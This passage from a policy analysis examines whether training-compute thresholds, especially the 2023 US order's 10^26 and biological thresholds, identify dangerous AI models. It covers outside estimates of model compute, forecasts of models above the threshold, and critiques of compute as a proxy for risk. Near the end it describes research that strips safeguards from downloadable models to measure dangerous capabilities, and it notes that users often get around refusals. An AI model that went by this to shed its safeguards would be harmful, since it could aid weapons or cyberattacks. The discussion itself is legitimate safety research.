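BIS's legal argument about the needs of defence manufacturers also applied poorly to biological models, since few manufacturers will depend on a protein model. BIS could instead have argued that the government needed to prepare for biological attacks, a danger the notice also mentions.

There appears to be no public record that BIS sent the separate survey, which it announced little more than four months before the order was revoked. BIS could still have sent it, because it already had general clearance to run industry surveys and could have written to a few developers without publishing a new rule. It may also have included some biology companies in its January 2024 survey, whose recipients it did not name.

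### Compute, data and safeguards

Later evidence has weakened the case for using compute to identify dangerous models. In 2026 Epoch AI published a survey of 1,196 biology-related AI models, most released after September 2024. Epoch AI concluded that "compute does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" for what these models can do, and that the amount and quality of data seemed to matter more. It suspected that compute was even less relevant to misuse.

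This was a judgement rather than an experimental result. Epoch AI had compute estimates for only a small share of the models, partly because their designs vary so much, but the slow growth in biology models' training compute since 2023 supports it. Epoch AI observed in 2024 that companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind regularly used ten or a hundred times as much compute on other kinds of model, so they could have trained much larger biology models if they had expected them to be much better. In 2026 the largest known biology training runs still used about a hundredth of the compute of the largest AI training runs overall.

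Other evidence, however, suggests that size still matters for some kinds of design. EvolutionaryScale tested versions of ESM3 from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters on the hard task of building a protein around a few atoms in fixed positions. The larger versions solved more of the problems, and additional training on the model's own best attempts increased their advantage. The company sells a large model, so it has an interest in this result, and the task had nothing to do with pathogens.

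Epoch AI also found that only 3.2 percent of the models, about 38, had any documented safeguards, and more than half of those were large general-purpose language models. Among the other models, 1.4 percent had documented safeguards. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a risk assessment before release.

Many of the models predict something harmless and do not need a safeguard. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers, then checked by hand every model that seemed to have a safeguard. This check would have removed false reports of safeguards but not found any that the language model missed, so 3.2 percent may be slightly too low. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

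A threshold of 10^23 operations would have left nearly all the models in Epoch AI's survey unreported, and the Johns Hopkins Center warned that the most harmful biology models might not be the largest ones. Most published models come from universities, many of which have budgets far too small to approach the threshold. Developers also often start from somebody else's model. In the survey, 253 models were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, including 58 based on Meta's ESM-2 family. Fine-tuning a small model on sensitive data takes very little compute. If the government also counted the original model's training, every adaptation of the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 would exceed the threshold, however harmless.

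### Controlling the data instead

If data matters more than compute, the government could regulate the data. The 2023 order took a step in this direction by commissioning a study of the security risks of training AI on biological data that the government owned or funded, especially data on pathogens.

The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), would sort new biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model might learn from it.

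| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on the traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
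| BDL-4 | Data on more dangerous variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that held the data, and take away only results that had passed a check. The operator could stop them from removing the weights of any model they had trained there on hazardous data.

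Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. These would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Scientists would use objective criteria to classify their own data before collecting it. A committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientists could appeal its decision. The restrictions would not apply to a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and researchers would need to share data on it quickly.

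The best evidence for this approach comes from ESM3 and Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale compared versions of ESM3 trained with and without data on viruses of concern. The version trained without that data did worse on tasks involving viruses and about as well on other proteins. Arc left viruses that infect complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data Arc had excluded, and its performance on those tasks improved.

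That last result supports the proposal's premise that a model's abilities depend on its data, but it also shows the proposal's main weakness. The researchers could restore what Arc had removed because the data was already public. The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, not the virus sequences that anyone can download today. Their value depends on how much more dangerous a model becomes when it also learns from laboratory measurements that scientists have not yet made or published.

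Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to a task in order to do it well, but they admit that they do not know this. They say the levels would need revising if models can learn enough from large amounts of ordinary sequence data. Some models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone. The Johns Hopkins Center describes the evidence on leaving data out of training as mixed. When researchers retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 without whole categories of protein shapes, it could still predict those shapes almost as well.

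Data controls would also conflict with another aim of US policy. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a federal commission on biotechnology calls biological data "especially important for unlocking AI's potential". Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit the conflict by leaving nearly all data at BDL-0, but researchers who study dangerous viruses to make vaccines would bear most of the burden.

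### The case for keeping a low compute threshold

In its submission, the Johns Hopkins Center recommended closer scrutiny of a biology model if the developer claimed that it had a worrying ability, if the developer had trained it on highly sensitive data, or if its training compute exceeded 10^23 operations. The first two conditions could catch a small but dangerous model. The third would catch large models that are likely to be among the most capable, even if nobody had yet noticed anything worrying about them.

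This is a better use of the number than the order's. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but it usually makes claims about a model's abilities only afterwards, and officials may disagree about which data is sensitive. The burden would also be small, because only a few known biology models have passed 10^23 operations and a short report on each would cost little compared with training it.

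A compute threshold could also reveal models that nobody has described publicly. Epoch AI based its survey on published papers and acknowledged that it knew little about what drug and biotechnology companies build internally. A company that keeps its model secret makes no public claims about it and may not disclose its training data, but it would still have to report large training runs if the government asked for the reports.

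## Which general-purpose models did the 10^26 threshold reach?

When Biden signed the order in October 2023, no known model was above the general threshold, though one protein model was already above the biological threshold. The first model that outsiders estimated was trained with more than 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. But the order also covered planned or ongoing training, and at least two companies were probably carrying out runs of this size while it was in force.

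Almost everything the public knows about which models reached the threshold comes from outside estimates. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. By mid-2025 it had found 33, and it marked only the total for Inflection-2 as reported directly by the developer. It estimated the others from parameters and tokens, or from chips and training time, when it had those figures. When it did not, it often inferred the compute from the model's test scores.

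In the table, the precision labels are Epoch AI's. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 and the hardware figure for GPT-4.5 follow from the standard formulas.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from chips and training time; low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from test scores and hardware; low precision |
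| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer disclosed parameters and tokens; high precision |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Developer disclosed parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Outside estimate from hardware, training time and company statements; high precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 | Outside estimates, the lower from test scores (low precision) and the higher from hardware |
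| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate; speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 | Outside judgement |

Only the two Grok models are clearly above the threshold, since Epoch AI's estimates would have to be more than four times too high for either to fall below it. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, which is half to twice the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is the model most clearly below the threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about a thirtieth of the threshold number of operations.

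Inferring compute from test scores is the weakest of the methods. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. To check the method, it left out known models one at a time and estimated their compute as if it knew nothing about their training. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third too low, and the estimate for an earlier DeepSeek model was more than four times the true figure.

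### When Biden signed the order

GPT-4 was the largest known model in October 2023, at about a fifth of the threshold. This estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be nearly five times too low for GPT-4 to have reached the threshold. Gemini Ultra followed in December at about half the threshold, so it would have reached the threshold if its estimate was too low by a factor of two. Epoch AI based that estimate on hardware details as well as test scores, which makes an error of that size less likely.

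The threshold was also high compared with the industry's total training compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) added up the training compute of all the 2023 models in Epoch AI's database of notable models and got 1.35 × 10^26 operations. A single model would have needed about three-quarters of that total to reach the threshold.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, 43 of them American. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were still the largest. The paper projected that the top models would pass 10^26 operations before the end of 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

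No released model reached the threshold, according to the available estimates. Every 2024 model with a compute figure in Epoch AI's list was below Gemini Ultra. The list has no figure for the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced that autumn, such as o1, but Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI had built them on GPT-4o or its smaller version and added between 1 and 30 percent to the base model's compute. Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4o was 5 × 10^25 operations, and adding 30 percent gives 6.5 × 10^25. Its range for the video generator Sora Turbo, 10^24 to 10^26, extended up to the threshold.

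The size of the largest known training run among released models stayed the same for over a year, then jumped about ninefold with Grok 3, just after the order was revoked. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, growth averaged about fivefold a year, slightly faster than Rahman and colleagues had assumed.

### The count of companies

In its proposed rule of September 2024, BIS made the only official estimate of how many companies the order reached. It estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies". It added in the Federal Register that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing Rahman and colleagues.

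BIS's count of fifteen companies included the owners of large clusters as well as the developers of models, which helps explain why it was that high when no released model was above the threshold. The developer of a model often does not own the cluster it was trained on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware in 2024 and trained its models in Microsoft's data centres. For one very large training run, OpenAI might therefore have had to report the model and Microsoft the cluster.

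The lower end of the range, zero, is harder to explain. BIS had sent developers its mandatory survey in January, so by September it presumably had a good idea whether anyone was above the thresholds. It may have been unsure how to apply its technical conditions. It may also have kept the range wide on purpose, because the survey answers were confidential and the industry was so small that an exact number could have revealed some of them.

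BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, but noted that Commerce could limit the increase by updating the technical conditions.

### Models in training

The words "in use" in BIS's sentence exclude models still in training. ABC News made the same distinction that month. It reported that no publicly available model met the threshold, but that some companies had probably started building models that would, and that those companies were supposed to be sharing information with the government.

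GPT-4.5 is the best candidate. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's main training run for the model probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. If so, the whole run took place while the order was in force and ended in the month BIS published its proposal. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, after the order was revoked.

Estimates of the run's compute fall on both sides of 10^26 operations. The test-score method gives 6.4 × 10^25. But Epoch AI also estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. The low ends of both ranges give 86 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision. The high ends give about 5.6 × 10^26.

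The hardware evidence seems stronger. Epoch AI said that it knew more about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, and it used the hardware figures to work out the cost. The average error of the test-score method is also large enough to lift the lower estimate above the threshold. That method assumes that a model's performance is normal for its compute, so it underestimates the compute of a model that performs worse than expected, and GPT-4.5 does seem to have disappointed OpenAI. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

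Low utilisation could still have kept the total below 10^26. If OpenAI had only 40,000 chips for 90 days and got 20 percent of their peak speed, the run would have taken about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, close to the test-score figure. Such low utilisation is somewhat plausible because OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters, and data moves more slowly between sites than within one. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying "We had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster had enough computing power. Even so, GPT-4.5 probably exceeded 10^26 operations, as it does under most combinations of Epoch AI's figures.

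The compute estimate for Grok 3 is firmer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations and puts the length of the largest training runs at about 100 days, based partly on Grok 3. If xAI had trained the model until the last day of February 2025, a 100-day run would have begun around 20 November 2024, two months before Trump revoked the order. The run must have begun even earlier, since xAI had released the model by the end of February and needed time to test it.

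A run of 4.6 × 10^26 operations spread evenly over 100 days passes 10^26 after about 22 days. Even if Grok 3 was trained on the latest possible dates, it would have crossed the threshold before Christmas. The order would therefore probably have covered Grok 3 before Trump revoked it, even on the strict reading of the interim condition, which excluded training that a company had only planned.

Neither company necessarily filed a report. The order instructed Commerce to require information, and the only request known to have gone out was the survey of 26 January 2024. OpenAI could have been planning GPT-4.5 by then, since the run seems to have started in May. xAI's run was perhaps ten months away, and the company may have had nothing definite to describe. If BIS's quarterly system had existed, OpenAI would have had to give notice in January 2024 of a run planned for May, and xAI in July of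 a run planned for November. Because BIS never put that system into force, the government may have learned about the first models above its threshold from public announcements. The survey answers could settle the question, but they are confidential.

### After the revocation

Within six months of the revocation, xAI had released two models above the threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic had probably or possibly released one each. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning wrote that two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 operations and about 30 exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25. The two were most likely Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, since Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 had not yet been released.

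GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This broke a trend in which OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version of GPT. Transformer calculated that another such increase would have required 10^27 operations for pre-training alone, ten times the threshold.

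The explanation is post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to make models reason through a problem before answering, and using more compute for this improved the models a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. To illustrate, it supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get an equally good model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These numbers are rough, and the reduction varies from one test to another.

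OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

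This makes it impossible to tell whether GPT-5 reached the threshold. If GPT-4.5 took 5 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 could have used half as many and still be well above it. If GPT-4.5 took 1.2 × 10^26, using a fifth fewer would put GPT-5 below it. A government relying on the general threshold might have received a report on GPT-4.5 but none on its successor, which outperformed it at programming and search.

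Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 as a whole probably took more compute, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The comparison could also change if OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5 and a regulator counted the operations used to generate it, as the European Commission does.

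Epoch AI did not expect the decline to last. By one estimate, the compute used for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match pre-training within eight months, and after that a developer could hardly expand either without increasing the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or training tasks.

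### Forecasts and the count so far

Two forecasts from spring 2025 give cumulative totals for models above 10^26 operations, which suggest how many models the threshold would have reached if the government had kept it unchanged.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
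| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | Over 200 |

Kumar and Manning started with the total computing power devoted to AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of it on training models for release, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models as it had been divided between 2017 and 2023. In those years, models ten times larger received, as a group, about ten times as much compute. They also guessed that the single largest model would receive between 5 and 50 percent of each year's total. They ran the calculation a thousand times with different values to get the intervals.

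They tested the method by estimating how many models exceeded lower thresholds from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

Epoch AI instead started by estimating the size of the largest training run, using projections of spending on the biggest cluster, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum as it had been since 2010. Its forecast for the start of 2027 varies widely, from about 10 models above the threshold if investment stalled and only a few companies stayed at the frontier, to about 80 if AI became very profitable and many companies competed. The two forecasts roughly agree, but this only weakly supports either one because both rely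 on Epoch AI's database.

Neither count exactly matches the number of models that the US government would have had to deal with. Kumar and Manning included models that developers train and offer only outside the United States, such as some Chinese models. Epoch AI, on the other hand, counted a model and its later post-trained versions as one, although a regulator might want a report on each.

The number of models known to have reached the threshold is at the low end of the forecasts. By the end of 2025 there were four (Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5) if all the doubtful cases count, and two if none do. Kumar and Manning's forecast interval for that date started at three. In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year,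 and at that rate the largest run should have reached about 3 × 10^27 operations by then.

Part of the gap may be real, because the shift to post-training let developers improve their models for a while without larger training runs. Kumar and Manning fitted their method to years before that shift, and Epoch AI acknowledged that its projections assumed a familiar pattern of training. But much of the gap probably comes from missing information. Even for 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable models it knew of, and leading companies have tended to publish less about training since then. Its method of estimating training compute from test scores does not help with reasoning models, because they also use extra compute while answering, so their scores do not reflect training compute in the usual way.

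The leading closed models of 2026 have no public estimates of training compute. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Epoch AI had predicted that it would take more compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether it did.

Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, covering any new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Their median forecast was steady at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, although the intervals ran from 6 to 35. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the order's threshold. A regulator would need to know the size of the largest run to use such a rule, and since mid-2025 everyone except the developers has had to guess it.

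## Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Counting models trained with more than 10^26 operations helps a government only if those models are more likely to be dangerous than models trained with fewer. Even defenders of compute thresholds call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. Some critics think it was always too crude to use, while others think it was reasonable in 2023 but has been getting worse since.

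Sara Hooker, who then led the non-profit research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). It called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler answered her the same summer.

### Does any study support 10^26?

Hooker complained that no government had explained its choice of threshold, which is true of the 2023 order. She added that the harms researchers have tied to scale appear far below 10^25 operations. For example, larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more rare fragments of their training data, which can expose private information. These harms therefore cannot justify a threshold of 10^26. Anyone who sets it there must be worried about harms that nobody has yet observed, and Hooker wanted governments to name them.

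The order's definition mentions weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, but the order never connected these risks to the compute threshold. Hooker doubted that anyone could connect them. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Performance at writing code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities have improved erratically. A developer planning its next model needs a forecast for a slightly larger training run, but a government needs one that holds for several years and several powers of ten of compute, where forecasts are weakest.

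Heim and Koessler accept that regulators are acting on the possibility of danger without proof of it. They replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribed the rules that used them. They have a point, at least about the order. Hooker wrote that the order sorted models into tiers of risk, but it only required developers to report on the larger ones. She also objected that two models trained with the same number of operations would be treated the same even if only one had learned to refuse dangerous requests. The order's drafters wanted this, because users can often get around a model's refusals.

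A government that only wants to examine unprecedented models can set a compute threshold without a study showing where danger begins. This justification lasts only until developers have built and tested models above the threshold. It was a good reason to choose 10^26 operations in October 2023, but a much weaker reason to keep that number after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025.

### Small models that beat larger ones

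Hooker's main evidence that compute was becoming a worse predictor of ability came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models on a standard set of tests. She tracked the best model submitted each day with no more than 13 billion parameters. In about two years, the average score of these daily leaders rose from 39 percent to 77 percent, and more and more larger models scored worse than the best small one. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

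*Small models, big threats* (2026) found the same trend in data on more than 5,000 models from the website Hugging Face. The model size needed for a competitive test score fell by as much as tenfold in a year.

Both studies measured parameters, though, and the order's threshold counts operations. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens, which took about 4 × 10^23 operations by the standard formula. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23, so the model with fewer parameters used nearly twice as much compute. Hooker's comparison with Falcon 180B still holds, because Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and therefore about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Her leaderboard still shows real progress, but it overstates how much the link between ability and compute had weakened. Developers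 may also have tuned some models to do well on tests they knew in advance.

Hooker is also right about the causes. Developers had learned to remove duplicates and poor text from their data, to teach models to follow instructions, and to train small models on the output of large ones. These methods get more capability from each operation, but developers of the largest models can use them too. Most of Hooker's examples compare a well-made recent model with an older or less carefully trained one. A threshold can still work despite such cases if, among models built at the same time with similar skill, those trained with more compute are usually better. Meta's larger Llama 3 models, for example, were better than its 8B version.

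### How far has the line drifted?

Better methods do change what a fixed number of operations can buy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Suppose that a certain ability took 10^26 operations in October 2023, and that the compute needed for it then fell by a constant factor, r, each year. After t years it would take:

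10^26 ÷ r^t operations

Estimates of r vary a good deal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The usual reference, a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated a doubling every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The table adds rates of threefold and sixfold a year as round-number examples.

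| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Operations needed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.5-fold | Doubling every nine months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Illustration | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | Illustration | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At any of these rates, a model could have the ability in October 2026 and be well below the threshold. At threefold a year, a developer would need about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At the same prices, the smaller run would cost $2.6 million, or about $1 million if computing power per dollar also doubled every 2.1 years. With that doubling, the cost at sixfold a year would be about $120,000.

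These figures are very uncertain. The slowest and fastest rates give answers that differ by a factor of more than thirty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed to plan a cyberattack falls at the same rate. Heim and Koessler pointed out that only a few papers had tried to measure algorithmic efficiency.

The threshold should not necessarily fall as fast as efficiency grows. Heim and Koessler treat the growth in efficiency as an upper limit on how quickly a regulator might need to lower the threshold, because an ability can become less dangerous as people adapt. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once software companies have used similar models to find and repair them. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani observed that automated tools for finding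 flaws have historically helped defenders more than attackers. If attackers gain more than defenders, however, this reason for lowering the threshold more slowly does not apply.

Regulators could correct for the drift by counting "effective compute", which credits a developer's better methods as if they were extra operations. If a new method let a developer match an older model with a quarter of the operations, each operation would count four times. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against this for the time being. The resulting figure depends on which test is used to compare the models, and the developer can calculate it only after training. The developer would also have to reveal how good its methods were.

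### Do the best models still use the most compute?

The drift matters less if the government's aim is to watch the most advanced models, whatever they can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on this ground. It accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new danger will probably appear in them first. In its article criticising compute-based policies, Epoch AI also expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing "at the top of compute spend".

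A fixed threshold can therefore keep covering the leading models long after it has stopped indicating any particular ability. Because the largest training runs grow while the threshold stays the same, it also covers more models behind the leaders each year. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a run that matched the record in one year would be a sixteenth the size of the record two years later, and a threshold set at that run's size would still cover it.

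The evidence from 2025 only partly supports this argument. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it at some tasks. This is a small exception, since GPT-5 was still a very large model from one of the biggest spenders, but even small exceptions can matter near the threshold. Outsiders cannot test the argument on the leading models of 2026.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites reports that the leading companies were struggling to build better models by enlarging pre-training, partly because good data was running short, though it notes that others disputed this. If extra pre-training stops improving models, developers have less reason to make the runs that a threshold was designed to detect. They may use the compute for reinforcement learning instead. A rule that counts post-training could still find the developers using the most compute,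 but one that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would increasingly miss them.

### Reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with relatively little extra compute, a problem that changing the threshold cannot solve. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason through problems. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

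Adding 10 percent to a model's pre-training compute would have cut its loss by only about half a percent under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. Epoch AI likewise expected that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of o1-high's gain came from the extra time it takes on each answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, although the model learned to use that time well through training.

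DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a similar case with better-documented figures. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. The two stages together used about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the general threshold.

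Heim and Koessler considered this kind of improvement before o1 came out. They did not expect post-training to let a model skip several generations, and they noted that some techniques work better on larger models. So far they seem to have been right about the size of the effect, since Epoch AI's later estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training falls within the 5- to 20-fold range they cited. But a saving of that size would use up the whole safety margin they suggested.

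Epoch AI's more serious objection is that operations are no longer interchangeable. An operation of reasoning training can now add far more ability than an operation of pre-training, and the mixture varies between developers, so two models with the same total may differ greatly. A regulator could account for steady improvement across all of training by lowering the threshold from time to time, but nobody knows what weight to give each kind of operation. The usual totals also leave out some of the work, such as training the separate "reward models" that grade the main model's attempts. The quality of this grading limits what the main model can learn.

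### Distillation

Distillation, in which a model learns from a larger "teacher" model, is another way to obtain ability with little training compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters. Training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used a related method for Llama 4, training the two smaller models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth.

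If these proportions held for a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the student would need only 6 × 10^24. This is only an illustration, because DistilBERT was a small model for analysing text, and modern chatbots may not compress as well. The rule would still have covered the teacher. Officials who had read the teacher's test results would know roughly what to expect from the student, because a student seldom does better than the model it copies.

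This reply holds only if the teacher model's developer reported it. A company could distil a model built abroad, or train on answers collected from a competitor's chatbot without permission. In the second case, the government might know all about the teacher but never learn that the student exists.

### Compute spent on answering

Users can often get better results from a trained model by using more compute on each answer (inference compute), letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that all of them count training compute and none imposes duties based on inference compute. In its hypothetical example, an ability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers at once, but only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly.

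Simply adding inference compute to the total would not help. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token. An attacker who ran it a thousand times on a problem, producing 100,000 tokens each time, would use 2 × 10^19 operations, a five-millionth of the general threshold. One H100 chip could do this in about 14 hours at the 40 percent utilisation assumed for training, though chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text. A popular chatbot uses far more inference compute than this attacker, mainly because it has many users.

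The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra compute spent on inference, when a model is answering, could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, and that this threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. The main limit he identified was that many inference techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute brings no further improvement. However, developers were quickly increasing the amount of compute that could be used before reaching it, and he pointed to a result in which performance kept rising as inference compute grew 10,000-fold.

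Ord suggested keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations of pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. In 2025 these might have been a distinct group of models. Reasoning training has since become so common among leading language models that the proposal would now be close to lowering the threshold to 10^24 for all of them.

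Tools can also make a model much more useful without further training. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, connects a model to files and software so that it can do programming work. Hooker gives the example of a model that can read whole books at once. A user could give it sensitive biological data that its developer had kept out of the training set. Neither change would affect the count of training operations, but a developer could test for their effects by giving the model tools and documents during red-teaming.

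### Evidence on dangerous abilities

Almost all of this evidence concerns general abilities, such as solving mathematics problems or answering multiple-choice science questions. There is little direct evidence on whether training compute predicts abilities relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) comes closest. It examines what happens when someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model. It estimates each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of dangerous questions the model responded to by its accuracy on harmless questions chosen to stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model that responded to half of the dangerous questions and got 60 percent of the harmless ones right would score 30 percent.

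In both model families tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions widened as the models grew. Developers tend to use similar data and methods for every model in a family, so size is a fairly good proxy for compute here. The result supports the view that more compute leads to more dangerous capabilities, at least when data and methods stay the same.

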